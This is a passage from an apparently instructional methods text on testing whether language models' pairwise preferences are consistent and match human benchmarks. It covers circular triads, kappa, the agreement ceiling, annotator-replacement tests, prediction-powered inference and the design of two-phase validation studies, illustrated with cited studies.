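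The mixture also doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B's Moral Machine answers broke the strong rule more often than a single order should, yet the fitted mixture gave nearly all the weight to one order. Something else, such as noise that varies between items, must have caused those violations.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence against the idea that inconsistent answers can generally be explained by several preference orders. Five models, with reasoning switched off, chose the worse of two moral violations, such as disloyalty and physical harm. Seven moral principles gave 21 pairs. The researchers tested six sets of examples of differing severity, each in two presentation orders, which made 60 sets of answers across the models. They read the probability of each choice directly from the model, so the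 results have no sampling error.

Of the 60 sets, 36 (60%) fitted one order under the weak rule, but only 13 (22%) fitted any mixture of orders. Neither result implies the other, as two examples show:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Fits one order under the weak rule? | Fits a mixture of orders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | No | Yes |

In the first example, every order in the mixture would have to place A above B and B above C. Every order would then place A above C, so A could not lose to C half the time. In the second example, the majorities form a cycle, but a mixture of orders such as ABC, BCA and CAB can produce them.

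The mixture model with Bradley–Terry scores can only produce win rates that fit some mixture of orders, so it could not exactly reproduce the other 47 sets. It might still predict them fairly well, since a set failed even if it missed the requirement only slightly. The 60% that fitted one order is far above chance, since tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would give a consistent order only 0.24% of the time.

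Wasson and colleagues also show that averaging can create consistency. When they averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models passed both tests. One of these was Gemini 2.5 Flash, although none of its separate sets had fitted a mixture. For the other three that passed, the order from the averages didn't match the order from any separate set. Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases, so averaging the two orders is a reasonable way to reduce position bias. Averaging over examples of different severity is harder to defend, because it combines answers to different questions. A researcher should average the two presentation orders for each pair but test each set of items separately.

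### Finding the cause of a contradiction

If a judge's answers form a circle, the researcher should first repeat the three questions. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. These rates fit the order A, B, C, but if each question is asked only once, the answers will form a circle 24% of the time, nearly as often as random answers would. Taking the majority of 101 independent answers to each question reduces this to about 2%. Near-ties are common, and reversals were concentrated among them in Denney and DiGiuseppe's study. If the majorities still form a circle but every win rate is close to 50%, the judge is best described as having no clear preference among the three.

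A circle in which each item beats the next 90% of the time needs another explanation. The judge may be using several criteria. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* describes treatments by the risk of immediate death, the years of life gained and the days of migraine per week. The researchers chose the values so that anyone who picks the treatment that is better on more of these criteria will produce a circle of preferences. Asking about each criterion separately can reveal this pattern, and the researcher can then decide whether the study needs one overall preference or several.

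If the judge seems to switch between orders, the researcher can try to find what triggers the switch by repeating the questions with the wording, item positions and surrounding task held fixed. If the answers come from a group of people, she can ask each person about all three pairs and check whether any one person's answers still form a circle.

When answers form circles, it is better to keep the original win rates and mark the affected items as unordered than to remove the circles by reversing a few answers. Gupta and Kumar tried reversing answers and found no consistent improvement in agreement with human rankings. Doing so also discards the evidence that the judge may have no single order.

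None of these checks works on a single complete ranking, because it can't contain a circle, but comparing several rankings can still reveal a problem. Suppose a model sorts the same three items three times, shuffled each time, and returns ABC, BCA and CAB. Each list is consistent on its own, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in two lists out of three. The researcher should then ask the model about those pairs directly.

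## Comparing a model's preferences with a human benchmark

A model can answer consistently and still prefer things that few people would choose. Comparing its preferences with a human benchmark measures how closely they match people's. The result depends on who the people were, how many of them judged each pair, and whether they compared the two items directly.

### What the benchmark contains

MindTailor is a system that writes supportive replies to people who post about their emotional struggles on Reddit. In *MindTailor*, Han, Cho and Bak (2026) evaluated it by asking five people with graduate training in psychology to read 100 posts, each with one reply from MindTailor and three from rival systems. These experts rated every reply from 1 to 5 on empathy, helpfulness, personalisation and understanding, then ranked the four replies by how much the writer of the post would probably like them.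 Three language models directly compared MindTailor's reply with each rival's.

The experts had not compared replies in pairs, so the researchers derived pairwise preferences from their answers in two ways. In the first, the preferred reply was the one with the higher average rating. In the second, it was the one with the higher rank. The table shows how often each model's preferences matched the derived ones.

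| Model | Pairs from ratings | Same, without ties | Pairs from rankings | Same, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 74% | 57% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 70% | 49% | 58% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 69% | 77% | 63% | 69% |

Switching from ratings to rankings lowered agreement by 6 to 12 percentage points, although nobody had changed an answer. This is probably because the models usually favoured MindTailor, and the experts favoured it more clearly in their ratings than in their rankings. MindTailor's average rating was 3.81, compared with 3.58 for its rival MentalAgora, but their average ranks were almost equal, at 2.12 and 2.14. MentalAgora scored highest on helpfulness, which counts for only a quarter of the average rating but may have mattered more when the experts ranked the replies.

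The rankings are the better benchmark here, because in ranking, the experts answered nearly the same question as the models. They also give lower figures than those in the paper's main text. If the experts had made pairwise judgements directly, there would have been no need to choose a conversion.

The results also depended on who ranked the replies. Han and colleagues had another 50 people each rank replies to their own posts. They gave MindTailor an average rank of 2.04 and MentalAgora 2.58, a much wider gap than in the experts' rankings. The two groups read different posts, which may explain some of the difference.

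Finally, a benchmark can show more agreement than the judges' first answers did. The experts agreed poorly at first, so the researchers clarified the criteria and asked those whose scores were furthest from the rest to rate again. The five experts' average rating then had a reliability of 0.645, which implies a reliability of only about 0.27 for a single expert by the Spearman–Brown formula.

### What each measure hides

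The simplest measure is the share of pairs on which the model and the benchmark agree. In the MindTailor study, leaving out ties raised this share by 6 to 10 points. A model that output a tie whenever its confidence was low could score very well on the remaining pairs, so a researcher should report agreement with and without ties, as well as the number of ties.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

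κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two judges chose independently, each keeping their usual share of each answer. Suppose people prefer a new system's answer to an old one's in 90 of 100 pairs. A model that always picks the new system agrees with them 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0, because it has shown no ability to spot the exceptions.

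In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5 Thinking matched the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5 and 64% for Gemini, which would happen if Gemini picked the experts' usual favourite more often than GPT-5 did. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which measures how well language models agree with one another as judges, notes a similar effect, in which kappa can be low even if raw agreement is fairly high because one system wins most comparisons.

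Kappa also depends on how the researcher labels the answers. If she randomises the positions and records "left" and "right" instead of "new" and "old", each answer is correct about half the time. The model that always picks the new system then has a kappa of 0.8 for the same choices. The "new" and "old" labels are better for testing whether a model predicts when people will not pick their usual favourite.

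Kendall's tau compares whole rankings, such as one fitted to a model's choices and one fitted to people's. It gives every reversed pair equal weight. With 20 policies, a tau of 0.8 means that the two rankings order 19 of the 190 pairs differently. This could result from many small shifts, or from the model ranking people's favourite policy last and the other 19 in the same order as people do.

The human ranking may also be uncertain. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, report that the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could have had a true rank anywhere from 1st to 29th. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the order of five models changed with prompt length, and that they could not determine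 the order from the votes for longer prompts. Before attributing a low tau to the model, a researcher should divide the human judges into two groups and calculate the tau between the groups' rankings.

None of these measures tests whether a model can predict how divided people are. The table shows two hypothetical models' predictions of the percentage of people who would choose the first item in each of five pairs.

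| Pair | People | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 98% | 48% |
| 2 | 58% | 98% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 98% | 66% |
| 4 | 75% | 98% | 74% |
| 5 | 90% | 98% | 91% |
| Majorities matched | | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average error | | 30 points | 1.8 points |

Model 1 matches every majority but describes a nearly even split as near-unanimity. Model 2 gets one majority wrong, in a pair where people are almost evenly divided, but is far more useful to anyone who needs to know how much people disagree. Model 1's error may be acceptable if only the final order matters. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) collected judgements from 102 people, about 11 for each response, and aimed only to match their overall ranking.

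To get a model's prediction of the percentage of people who would choose an item, the researcher has to ask for a percentage. If she instead asks which item most people would choose and repeats the question 20 times, the share of each answer measures how consistent the model is, which can be very different from how much people agree.

Temperature scaling, used in *Who can we trust?* (2026), can partly correct overconfident predictions. It divides the log odds of every prediction by one number, chosen to match the model's confidence to human judgements as closely as possible. Dividing by 4 would turn Model 1's 98% into about 73% and reduce its average error from 30 points to 12.5. But Model 1 would still give the same figure for all five pairs, because scaling can't add information about which pairs are close.

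Estimating what share of people prefer an item takes more human judges than finding out whether a majority prefers it. If 70% of a population prefers an item and three people judge it, the observed share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A model that correctly predicted 70% would differ from the observed share by 21 points on average. The average difference would be 11 points with 11 judges and about 4 points with 100.

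### The agreement ceiling

People disagree with one another, so no model can agree with all of them. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of people prefer one item and 30% prefer the other. A model that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, which is the highest rate any model can reach and is called the agreement ceiling. Two randomly chosen people agree if both side with the majority (0.7 × 0.7, or 49%) or both side with the minority (0.3 × 0.3, or 9%), so they agree only 58% of the time.

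The ceiling on a model's agreement with the benchmark is higher if the benchmark is the majority verdict of several judges, because a larger sample is more likely to have the same majority as the population.

| Judges per pair | Agreement of a model that knows every population majority | Agreement of one more randomly chosen person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% |
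| 11 | 92.2% | 66.9% |

A score of 78% would therefore be close to the ceiling against three judges but well below the ceiling against 11. Judges disagree more on some real pairs than on others, so a researcher has to estimate the ceiling from their answers.

A model's agreement with the majority isn't directly comparable to people's agreement with each other, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the model matched the majority's view of which argument was more persuasive 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. These figures don't show that the model judges better than a person. On average, 65.2% of the people who judged a pair sided with its majority. The model's 72.0% can be higher because that average limits only its agreement with individuals. A fairer test removes one person at a time and compares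 how often that person and the model each agree with everyone else. In 84.1% of such comparisons, the model agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the removed person did.

The results in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) call for the same caution. Three people judged each of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues. The model matched the majority judgment 81.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64, while agreement among the human judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52.

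Using agreement among human experts as a ceiling also helps show how large a model's improvement is. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised the kappa with the human majority from 0.48 to 0.591. The experts' kappa with one another was 0.724, so the newer model closed nearly half of the gap.

When the benchmark is one person's answers, that person's consistency limits how closely a model can match them. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment, people gave the same answer 68% of the time when asked again after three days. If all pairs were equally difficult and the two answers were independent, each person would give their usual answer 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would then match only 80% of their actual answers.

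### Can a model replace a human judge?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a formal test that also removes one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest of the group. The model gets a small allowance because it costs less. If it does well enough against at least half of the people, the test supports using it in place of a human judge.

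This test requires the same people to judge every item, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by repeatedly drawing a random sample of items with three human answers each. For each sample, it replaces one of the three answers with the model's and uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much agreement changes. The model passes if agreement falls by no more than a set margin in at least 95% of the samples. The default margin is 10% of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha), so an alpha of 0.28 gives a margin of 0.072.

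Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 35.3%. The pass rate rose to 47.3% when each model used whichever prompt worked best for it, though trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about persuasion or one about loneliness. About 100 items were often enough for a model to pass.

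The researchers knew the correct labels for one image dataset. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The test is least informative when people agree least, and people often disagree about preferences. In most of the study's datasets of preferences between AI outputs, alpha was below 0.2. Because the margin grows with disagreement, a model that answers at random can pass when alpha is very low. For example, if alpha is 0.05 and a random answer replaces one of three human answers, only one of the three pairs still compares two human answers, so alpha falls to roughly 0.017. That drop of 0.033 is well within the margin of 0.095. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, a threshold that *STATe-of-Thoughts* did not meet, with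 an alpha of 0.118.

A model can also pass by matching the largest group's views. In simulations with two groups that held different views, a model that matched the larger group usually passed, while one that matched the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. If the study needs to represent both groups, the researcher can run the test separately in each. Without information about groups, the researcher can use a stricter version that also fails a model for making the answers too uniform.

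Passing the test supports replacing one human answer per item, but not all of them. Three answers from the same model would share its biases, and using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot answers, the majority vote of eight models predicted people's preferences less well than one small model trained on human preferences. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the majority vote of three models matched the experts 69.2% of the time, less often than the best of the three did alone.

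### Correcting many model judgements with a few human ones

A model that fails a replacement test can still be useful if people judge some of the same pairs. Suppose a model compares answers from systems P and Q on 10,000 questions and prefers P's answer 70% of the time. On another 200 questions, the model prefers P's answer 71% of the time and people prefer it 62%, so the model overstates P's win rate by about 9 points. Subtracting 9 from 70 gives a corrected estimate of 61%.

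This method is called prediction-powered inference. It works even if the model is biased, provided the 200 questions are randomly drawn from the same kind of questions as the 10,000. The gain in precision depends on how often the model and the people agree on individual questions. With the 200 human judgements alone, the margin of error would be about 6.7 points. If the model and the people disagree on 15% of questions, the corrected estimate has a margin of 5.3 points, which would otherwise take about 320 human judgements. If they disagree on 30%, the margin is 7.5 points, wider than without the model. Newer versions therefore multiply the model's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, where 0 means the model is ignored.

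Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, applied the method to 12 language models from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). They repeatedly drew 6,336 comparisons, had GPT-4 judge all of them and used human votes for 990. For each model, they calculated a rank-set, the range of ranks it could plausibly hold. They compared these rank-sets with those from human votes on all 6,336 comparisons.

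With GPT-4's judgements alone, the most likely place differed from the human benchmark for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. With the correction, it differed for 3. GPT-4's rank-sets were also narrower before the correction, which made the wrong order look more certain. Adding GPT-4's or Claude 3 Opus's judgements to the 990 human votes gave a better balance of precision and accuracy than the votes alone, but adding GPT-3.5's did not.

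Chatzi and colleagues assumed that people judged a random sample of comparisons. But leaderboards often choose pairs based on earlier votes, for example to separate two systems with similar scores. Sargent and colleagues extend the method to this case by giving more weight to pairs that were unlikely to be selected. They also estimate a separate weight for the model's judgements of each pair of systems, since the model may predict people's judgements well for some pairs and badly for others. In simulations, their method cut costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

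They also prove that human judgements remain necessary unless a model predicts every individual answer perfectly. If people's preferences vary at all and the chance of asking them about a pair shrinks towards zero, no method can keep estimating that pair's win rate with the usual precision.

*BayesJudge* (2026) builds one statistical model of both human and language-model judges. It assumes that people can hold different views of a pair, that each person has their own pattern of mistakes, and that each language model has its own position bias. This can make fuller use of scarce data, but the results depend on whether those assumptions are right. By contrast, prediction-powered inference needs no assumptions about how the language model makes errors.

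### Whose taste in films do models share?

Researchers studying a model's own preferences sometimes compare them with existing records of human taste instead of recruiting judges. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral which of two films they preferred. The 200 films came from a ranking based on critics' lists and from a list of the highest-grossing films. Forty were on both lists, 80 only on the critics' list and 80 only on the box-office list.

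The models saw only film titles and years, in random order, and had to answer "A" or "B". Each model made 20,000 comparisons in five runs. An adaptive method first covered all the films, then concentrated on close pairs and the upper part of the ranking. The researchers calculated Bradley–Terry scores and tested the answers in four ways.

| Check | Result | Standard set in advance |
|---|---|---|
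| Asking the same question ten times | 95.9% to 100% matched the most common answer | At least 95% |
| Comparing rankings from the five runs | Average correlation of 0.83 to 0.93 | Above 0.80 |
| Asking which film the model prefers, likes more or finds closer to its taste (four larger models) | Average correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 | Above 0.80 |
| Counting circular triads | 3.8% to 12.7% | None |

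The agreement between runs and between wordings is good evidence of stable preferences. The other two results are weaker evidence because the temperature was 0, so answers would rarely vary. Jee and Shaw note that circular triads were also rarer than the 16.1% to 19.9% expected under the Bradley–Terry model, but that model assumes some randomness in every answer, and a temperature of 0 removes most of it.

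All eight models favoured films that were only on the critics' list over those only on the box-office list, choosing them in 65.6% to 87.8% of comparisons. For each of the four companies, the larger of its two models chose the critics' films more often, by 7.1 to 17.5 percentage points. Films on both lists also beat those only on the box-office list, but they had no consistent advantage over those only on the critics' list.

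Much of the models' apparent agreement with critics is also agreement with the people who rate films on the website IMDb. Films only on the critics' list had a median IMDb user rating of 7.81 out of 10, compared with 6.98 for those only on the box-office list. Jee and Shaw used regression to separate these influences. After accounting for a film's era and its number of IMDb votes, a measure of how well known it is, they found that the models scored the critics' films 1.44 standard deviations higher than the box-office films. Adding IMDb users' ratings to the regression raised the share of variation explained from 40.5% to 54.0% and halved the gap to 0.70, which is still a clear preference for the critics' films.

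These estimates are less certain than estimates from 1,600 independent data points would be, because the data are eight models' scores for the same 200 films. IMDb ratings are also an imperfect measure of public taste, because the people who rate an obscure film are mostly those who chose to watch it. Researchers would need to ask ordinary viewers the same questions, about pairs of films they have seen, to find out whether the models share their preferences.

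The right benchmark also depends on how the question is worded. When Jee and Shaw asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the rankings correlated at only about 0.26 to 0.31 with those from the other wordings. Critics' lists may be a reasonable benchmark for a model's stated preferences, but its recommendations for a general audience should be compared with that audience's choices.

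### When disagreement is an error

Whether a model's disagreement with people is an error depends on the model's role. If the model is predicting what people will choose, any difference beyond the margin of error is a mistake, even if the model's own choice would be wiser. If the study is measuring the model's own preferences, disagreement is a finding. For example, a model that prefers the critics' favorite films hasn't made a mistake, although its preference could matter if it chooses films for other people.

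The hardest case is a model that judges quality, because it may disagree with people about the facts or about what matters most. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this distinction with 21 models and 50,013 pairs of answers. Each model chose the better answer overall and compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. For one pair of home-workout plans, 8 models preferred one plan and 11 the other. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful, so the models disagreed about which quality mattered more.

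When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes. This figure somewhat overstates agreement because it excludes two models with severe position bias and any attribute on which a model changed its answer when the order was reversed. Seven people judged 21 pairs chosen because models disagreed about them, and they also agreed more often on attributes (92.8%) than on overall choices (57.6%).

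If a model identifies the same qualities as people but weighs them differently, the researcher can change the weights. Cao and colleagues used part of the data to learn which attributes predicted the reference labels, some of which came from people and others from AI or benchmark criteria. They then used the learned weights to combine each model's attribute judgements. On the remaining data, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and agreement increased for all 21 models. Reweighting changes how the attribute judgements are combined, not how accurate they are, so the gain is worthwhile only if the labels represent the standard the researcher wants.

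Reweighting does not correct factual errors. When models chose different winners, their agreement was only 64.2% on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct. At least one model in each of these disagreements may be wrong, and so may the people in the benchmark. The researcher should check such cases against a reliable source instead of counting votes.

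## Organising a two-phase validation study

The term "two-phase" covers several kinds of study. In some, people write questions in the first phase and a model answers them in the second. In others, a model judges thousands of items before people check a sample, a cheap first round narrows down the items for a more careful second round, or new judges test labels that someone else collected years earlier. Only some of these designs test whether a model's preferences match people's, so a researcher should decide what the second phase is for before recruiting anyone.

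### People write the questions, then a model answers them

In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) began with a Delphi study, which questions experts in several rounds and shows them a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Ten experts met to discuss which values an AI system for teaching should have, and the results became a list of 48 principles. In the next round, 23 experts rated the importance of each principle from 1 to 9. They reached consensus on 29, meaning at least 70% of them rated the principle 8 or 9 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point.

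Seventeen experts returned for a final round on disputed points. One question was what an AI system should do when a learner is under stress. One expert wanted it to give emotional support itself, eight wanted it to recognise the stress and refer the learner to a person, and eight thought each approach was appropriate in some situations.

For the second phase, Autenrieth turned each principle into three scenarios: one that follows it, one that is neutral and one that violates it. The 144 scenarios form 10,296 pairs. GPT-5.1 chose between the scenarios in each pair ten times, five times in each order, which produced 102,960 answers. It chose the same scenario all ten times in 74% of pairs, and only 22 of 10,000 randomly drawn triads were circular. A single set of utilities reproduced 92.8% of its preferences.

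These figures partly reflect how easy the choices were. Two-thirds of the pairs contained different kinds of scenario, such as one that follows a principle and one that violates another. The scenario with the highest utility was an AI system that adapts automatically to a learner's visual impairment, and the one with the lowest was a system that portrays Western culture as superior. Counting circular triads only among the 48 scenarios that follow a principle would be a harder test.

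Autenrieth concludes that GPT-5.1 largely matches the experts where they agree with one another and takes clear positions where they don't. The main evidence for the second claim is that scenarios about emotions won 60% of their comparisons, more than any other topic, although the experts reached no consensus on any of the four principles involved. But each topic's win rate is an average over scenarios that follow, ignore and violate its principles, so a topic can have a high win rate because its violations are mild. The scenario about Western culture lowers the win rate for worldview, however strongly GPT-5.1 favours that topic's principles.

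The experts also rated principles one at a time and never compared scenarios, so we don't know which of two scenarios they would have chosen. Their work helped make the questions relevant to teaching, but it didn't provide a human benchmark for the answers. A researcher could create one by asking other educators to judge a random sample of the same pairs, with the same wording.

### A model judges everything, then people check a sample

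Statisticians usually use "two-phase sampling" differently, to mean taking a cheap but fallible measurement of every item and an expensive, more trustworthy one of a sample. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) cites an early example from 1970, in which Tenenbein worked out how large the two samples should be for a given cost and precision.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* has a similar design. The researchers generated 5,000 arguments for banning single-use plastics, had GPT-5-mini judge 50,000 random pairs of them, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores. They then selected 50 pairs for people to judge: 17 whose scores differed by less than 1, 17 whose scores differed by 1 to 2, and 16 whose scores differed by 2 or more. Sampling from each group in this way, called stratified sampling, ensured that people judged both close and clear cases.

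The researchers recruited 310 people online and asked each to judge ten pairs. They showed each pair in one order to some participants and in the reverse order to others. They also added two attention checks, each pairing a highly ranked argument with a deliberately degraded one. After they removed duplicate submissions and anyone who failed a check, 288 participants remained, with about 58 judgements per pair.

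The model agreed with the majority on 72% of pairs, and this rate hardly varied with the score gap. It matched the majority in 12 of 17 pairs with a small gap, 12 of 17 with a medium gap and 12 of 16 with a large one. If large gaps in the model's scores reflected differences that people also notice, agreement should have risen with the gap. With so few pairs in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate rise.

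The three groups probably don't make up equal shares of all possible pairs, so 72% may not be the rate for the whole pool. The difference is small here, because any weighting of the three rates gives between 71% and 75%. The small number of pairs is a bigger limitation. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, even if thousands of people judge each one. The same 2,880 judgements could have covered about 260 pairs with 11 people each, which would have reduced the margin to between 5 and 6 points. But smaller panels more often choose the argument that most people like less.

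### A cheap first round narrows down the items

In *Assessing top-k preferences*, Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020) wanted to find the five best answers to each of 173 questions used to test search systems. Assessors had already graded 29,350 passages from 0 to 4, but many tied. For the question "What foods contain high levels of iron?", 55 passages received the top grade.

The researchers kept the passages with the highest grade for each question and added lower-graded ones only when a question had fewer than five. This left 2,673 passages. Online workers then compared each passage with seven or eight others chosen at random, and the researchers dropped the passages that did not win a majority of their comparisons. They repeated this until no more than nine passages remained for each question, then had workers compare every remaining pair.

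The whole process took 15,349 comparisons and cost $3,879.60, or about 25 cents per comparison. One question alone started with 112 candidates, which form 6,216 pairs, so comparing every pair from the beginning would have been far more expensive.

To check the results, the researchers judged the passages themselves in a knockout tournament. Their winner was the workers' first choice for 36% of questions and among the workers' top five for 82%. The 36% is less worrying than it looks because several passages may have been almost equally good. The researchers also noticed that the workers seemed to prefer more direct answers and tolerate long ones less.

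However, both methods started from the same 2,673 passages, so comparing them couldn't reveal good answers that the grades had already excluded, and Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that there were probably some. Almost a third of the workers' first choices had a grade below the highest awarded for the question, even though the researchers considered lower-graded passages only when top-graded ones were scarce.

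The random comparisons could also eliminate good passages. Suppose ten passages remain and each faces seven of the other nine. The fifth-best passage has a 28% chance of facing all four of the better ones. It would then lose four of its seven comparisons and drop out, even if every worker judged correctly. (The paper puts this chance at "more than" 12%.) A researcher who uses a cheap first round should therefore include a random sample of the rejected items in the second round to estimate how many good ones the first round missed.

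### New judgements test old labels

A second phase can also test the human benchmark. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) studied how to score texts on qualities that vary by degree, such as how much fear of immigration a survey response expresses. An earlier research team had asked online workers which of two responses expressed more fear, and Licht and colleagues turned the answers into Bradley–Terry scores. They also had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rate each response from 1 to 9.

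The two sets of scores put some pairs of responses in opposite orders. The researchers selected 60 pairs with especially strong disagreements and asked four people to judge them directly, without revealing which order came from which method. The majority agreed with the model on 41 pairs and with the older human scores on only one. On the other 18, the vote supported neither order.

This is strong evidence that the model was usually right in those 60 pairs, but it doesn't show that the model is generally better than the human judges. The researchers left out every pair on which the two methods agreed, and both methods could be wrong about some of those. If strong disagreements made up 5% of all pairs, correcting every one would change the older scores' accuracy by at most five percentage points. The panel also had only four judges, including two of the paper's authors, and the judges agreed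 only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.413).

The older labels for these pairs were also implied. Licht and colleagues deduced them from scores based on comparisons with many other responses, and the original workers may never have compared the two responses directly. The result is therefore better evidence against trusting every order that Bradley–Terry scores imply than against trusting direct human judgements.

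### Keeping the second phase independent

The second phase is a fair test only if the researcher fixes the predictions before she sees the new answers. Otherwise she can keep changing the prompt until the model does well. Suppose she tries ten prompts, and with each one the model would match people on 70% of pairs in the long run. If errors were independent across prompts, the best of the ten results would be a match on about 79% of 60 test pairs, on average. Similar prompts lead to similar errors, so the actual overestimate would be smaller.

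Before the second phase, the researcher should save, for every pair, the model's prediction and the label the lists imply. She should also write down how she will treat ties and refusals, and which main result she will report. She can experiment with prompts on separate pairs.

The judges in the second phase should come from the same population as those in the first, but they should be different people. Someone who has already ranked the items may repeat what they remember. If the first group had unusual tastes, asking the same people again would make those tastes look typical. Studies of individual preferences are an exception, because finding out whether a list captures one person's preferences requires questioning that person again after a gap.

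Using new judges doesn't help much if they can see the answer they are supposed to check. *RobustMAD* (2026), which evaluates AI assistants for detecting anomalies, used GPT-5 to grade the assistants' answers. Five experts then checked the grades for 370 questions. They were chosen because they had not helped to prepare the questions, so earlier work would not influence them. But each expert saw GPT-5's grade and explanation before judging the grade, and they agreed with it 93.8% of the time. They might have agreed less often if they had graded the answers themselves first.

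*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a better procedure, in which experts saw neither the name of the model that produced an answer nor the AI judge's grade. In a study of preferences, the judges shouldn't know which item the model or the lists favour. The researcher should also randomise which item appears first, so that the order doesn't reveal the prediction.

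### Choosing and weighting the pairs

The second phase needs to include pairs that the lists never covered, because leaving them out causes what medical researchers call verification bias. If doctors give a definitive test only to patients whose screening test was positive, they never discover the cases that the screening missed. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* cites a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes showing that the analysis has to account for this selection.

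A practical solution is to group the pairs by how strongly the lists support an order, then draw a random sample from every group, including the one with no support. If the researcher checks 20 of the 80 pairs in a group, each checked pair should count as four, just as Chen and colleagues gave more weight to comparisons between rarely seen wines. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) includes this method, inverse-probability weighting, among the usual ones for analysing two-phase samples.

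Weighting can't compensate for items that had no chance of selection. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) describes a sample of texts about research funding, grouped by how three language models had classified them. Within each group, texts involving larger sums of money were more likely to be selected, and 391 texts had no chance of selection. That may not matter much for estimating a total in dollars, but the sample would provide no information about how many of those 391 texts the models had misclassified.

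*LLMpedia* (2026) shows why the weights matter. One language model wrote an encyclopedia, and another judged whether the evidence supported its claims, refuted them or left them unverifiable. The researchers selected 33 claims with each verdict for human experts to check. The experts classified 37 as supported, 24 as refuted and 38 as unverifiable. The researchers argue that their main result, that 68.4% of claims are true, is robust because the disagreements largely cancel out.

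Refuted claims made up a third of the sample, but the paper's headline figures imply that only about 1% of claims are refuted. Mistakes about supported claims should therefore count far more than mistakes about refuted ones, and errors that cancel out in a balanced sample may not cancel out across the whole encyclopedia.

Weighting doesn't always make much difference. In *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), language models classified political statements about the US central bank, and their majority verdict matched the human consensus 78.8% of the time without weighting and 81% with it. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports unweighted figures and explains that they describe only the sample, which deliberately included many borderline cases. This is reasonable if the reader doesn't need an overall rate.

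The number of items people need to check depends on how well the model predicts their answers. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning such studies, which can be rearranged as

1/*n*\* = *R*²/*N* + (1 − *R*²)/*n*.

Here *n*\* is the number of human ratings needed for the desired precision without a model, *N* is the number of items the model rates, and *n* is the number that people rate. *R*² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings can predict. Suppose 200 human ratings would be enough without a model. If *R*² is 0.7 and the model rates 2,000 items, people need to rate only 65. Adding more model ratings would reduce that number only slightly, because it can't fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here. If *R*² is only 0.1, people still have to rate at least 180 items.

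It also helps to check more items in groups where the model predicts people's ratings poorly, but the savings are usually modest. In one of Kim's examples, the model has an *R*² of 0.8 in one group of 500 items and 0.3 in another. The best plan needs 94 human ratings, while the formula gives about 101 if people check the same share of both groups. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) found a similar pattern. Sampling from groups reduced the share of texts that people had to read from 22% to 18%, but moving more of the work to particular groups added little.

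### A worked example

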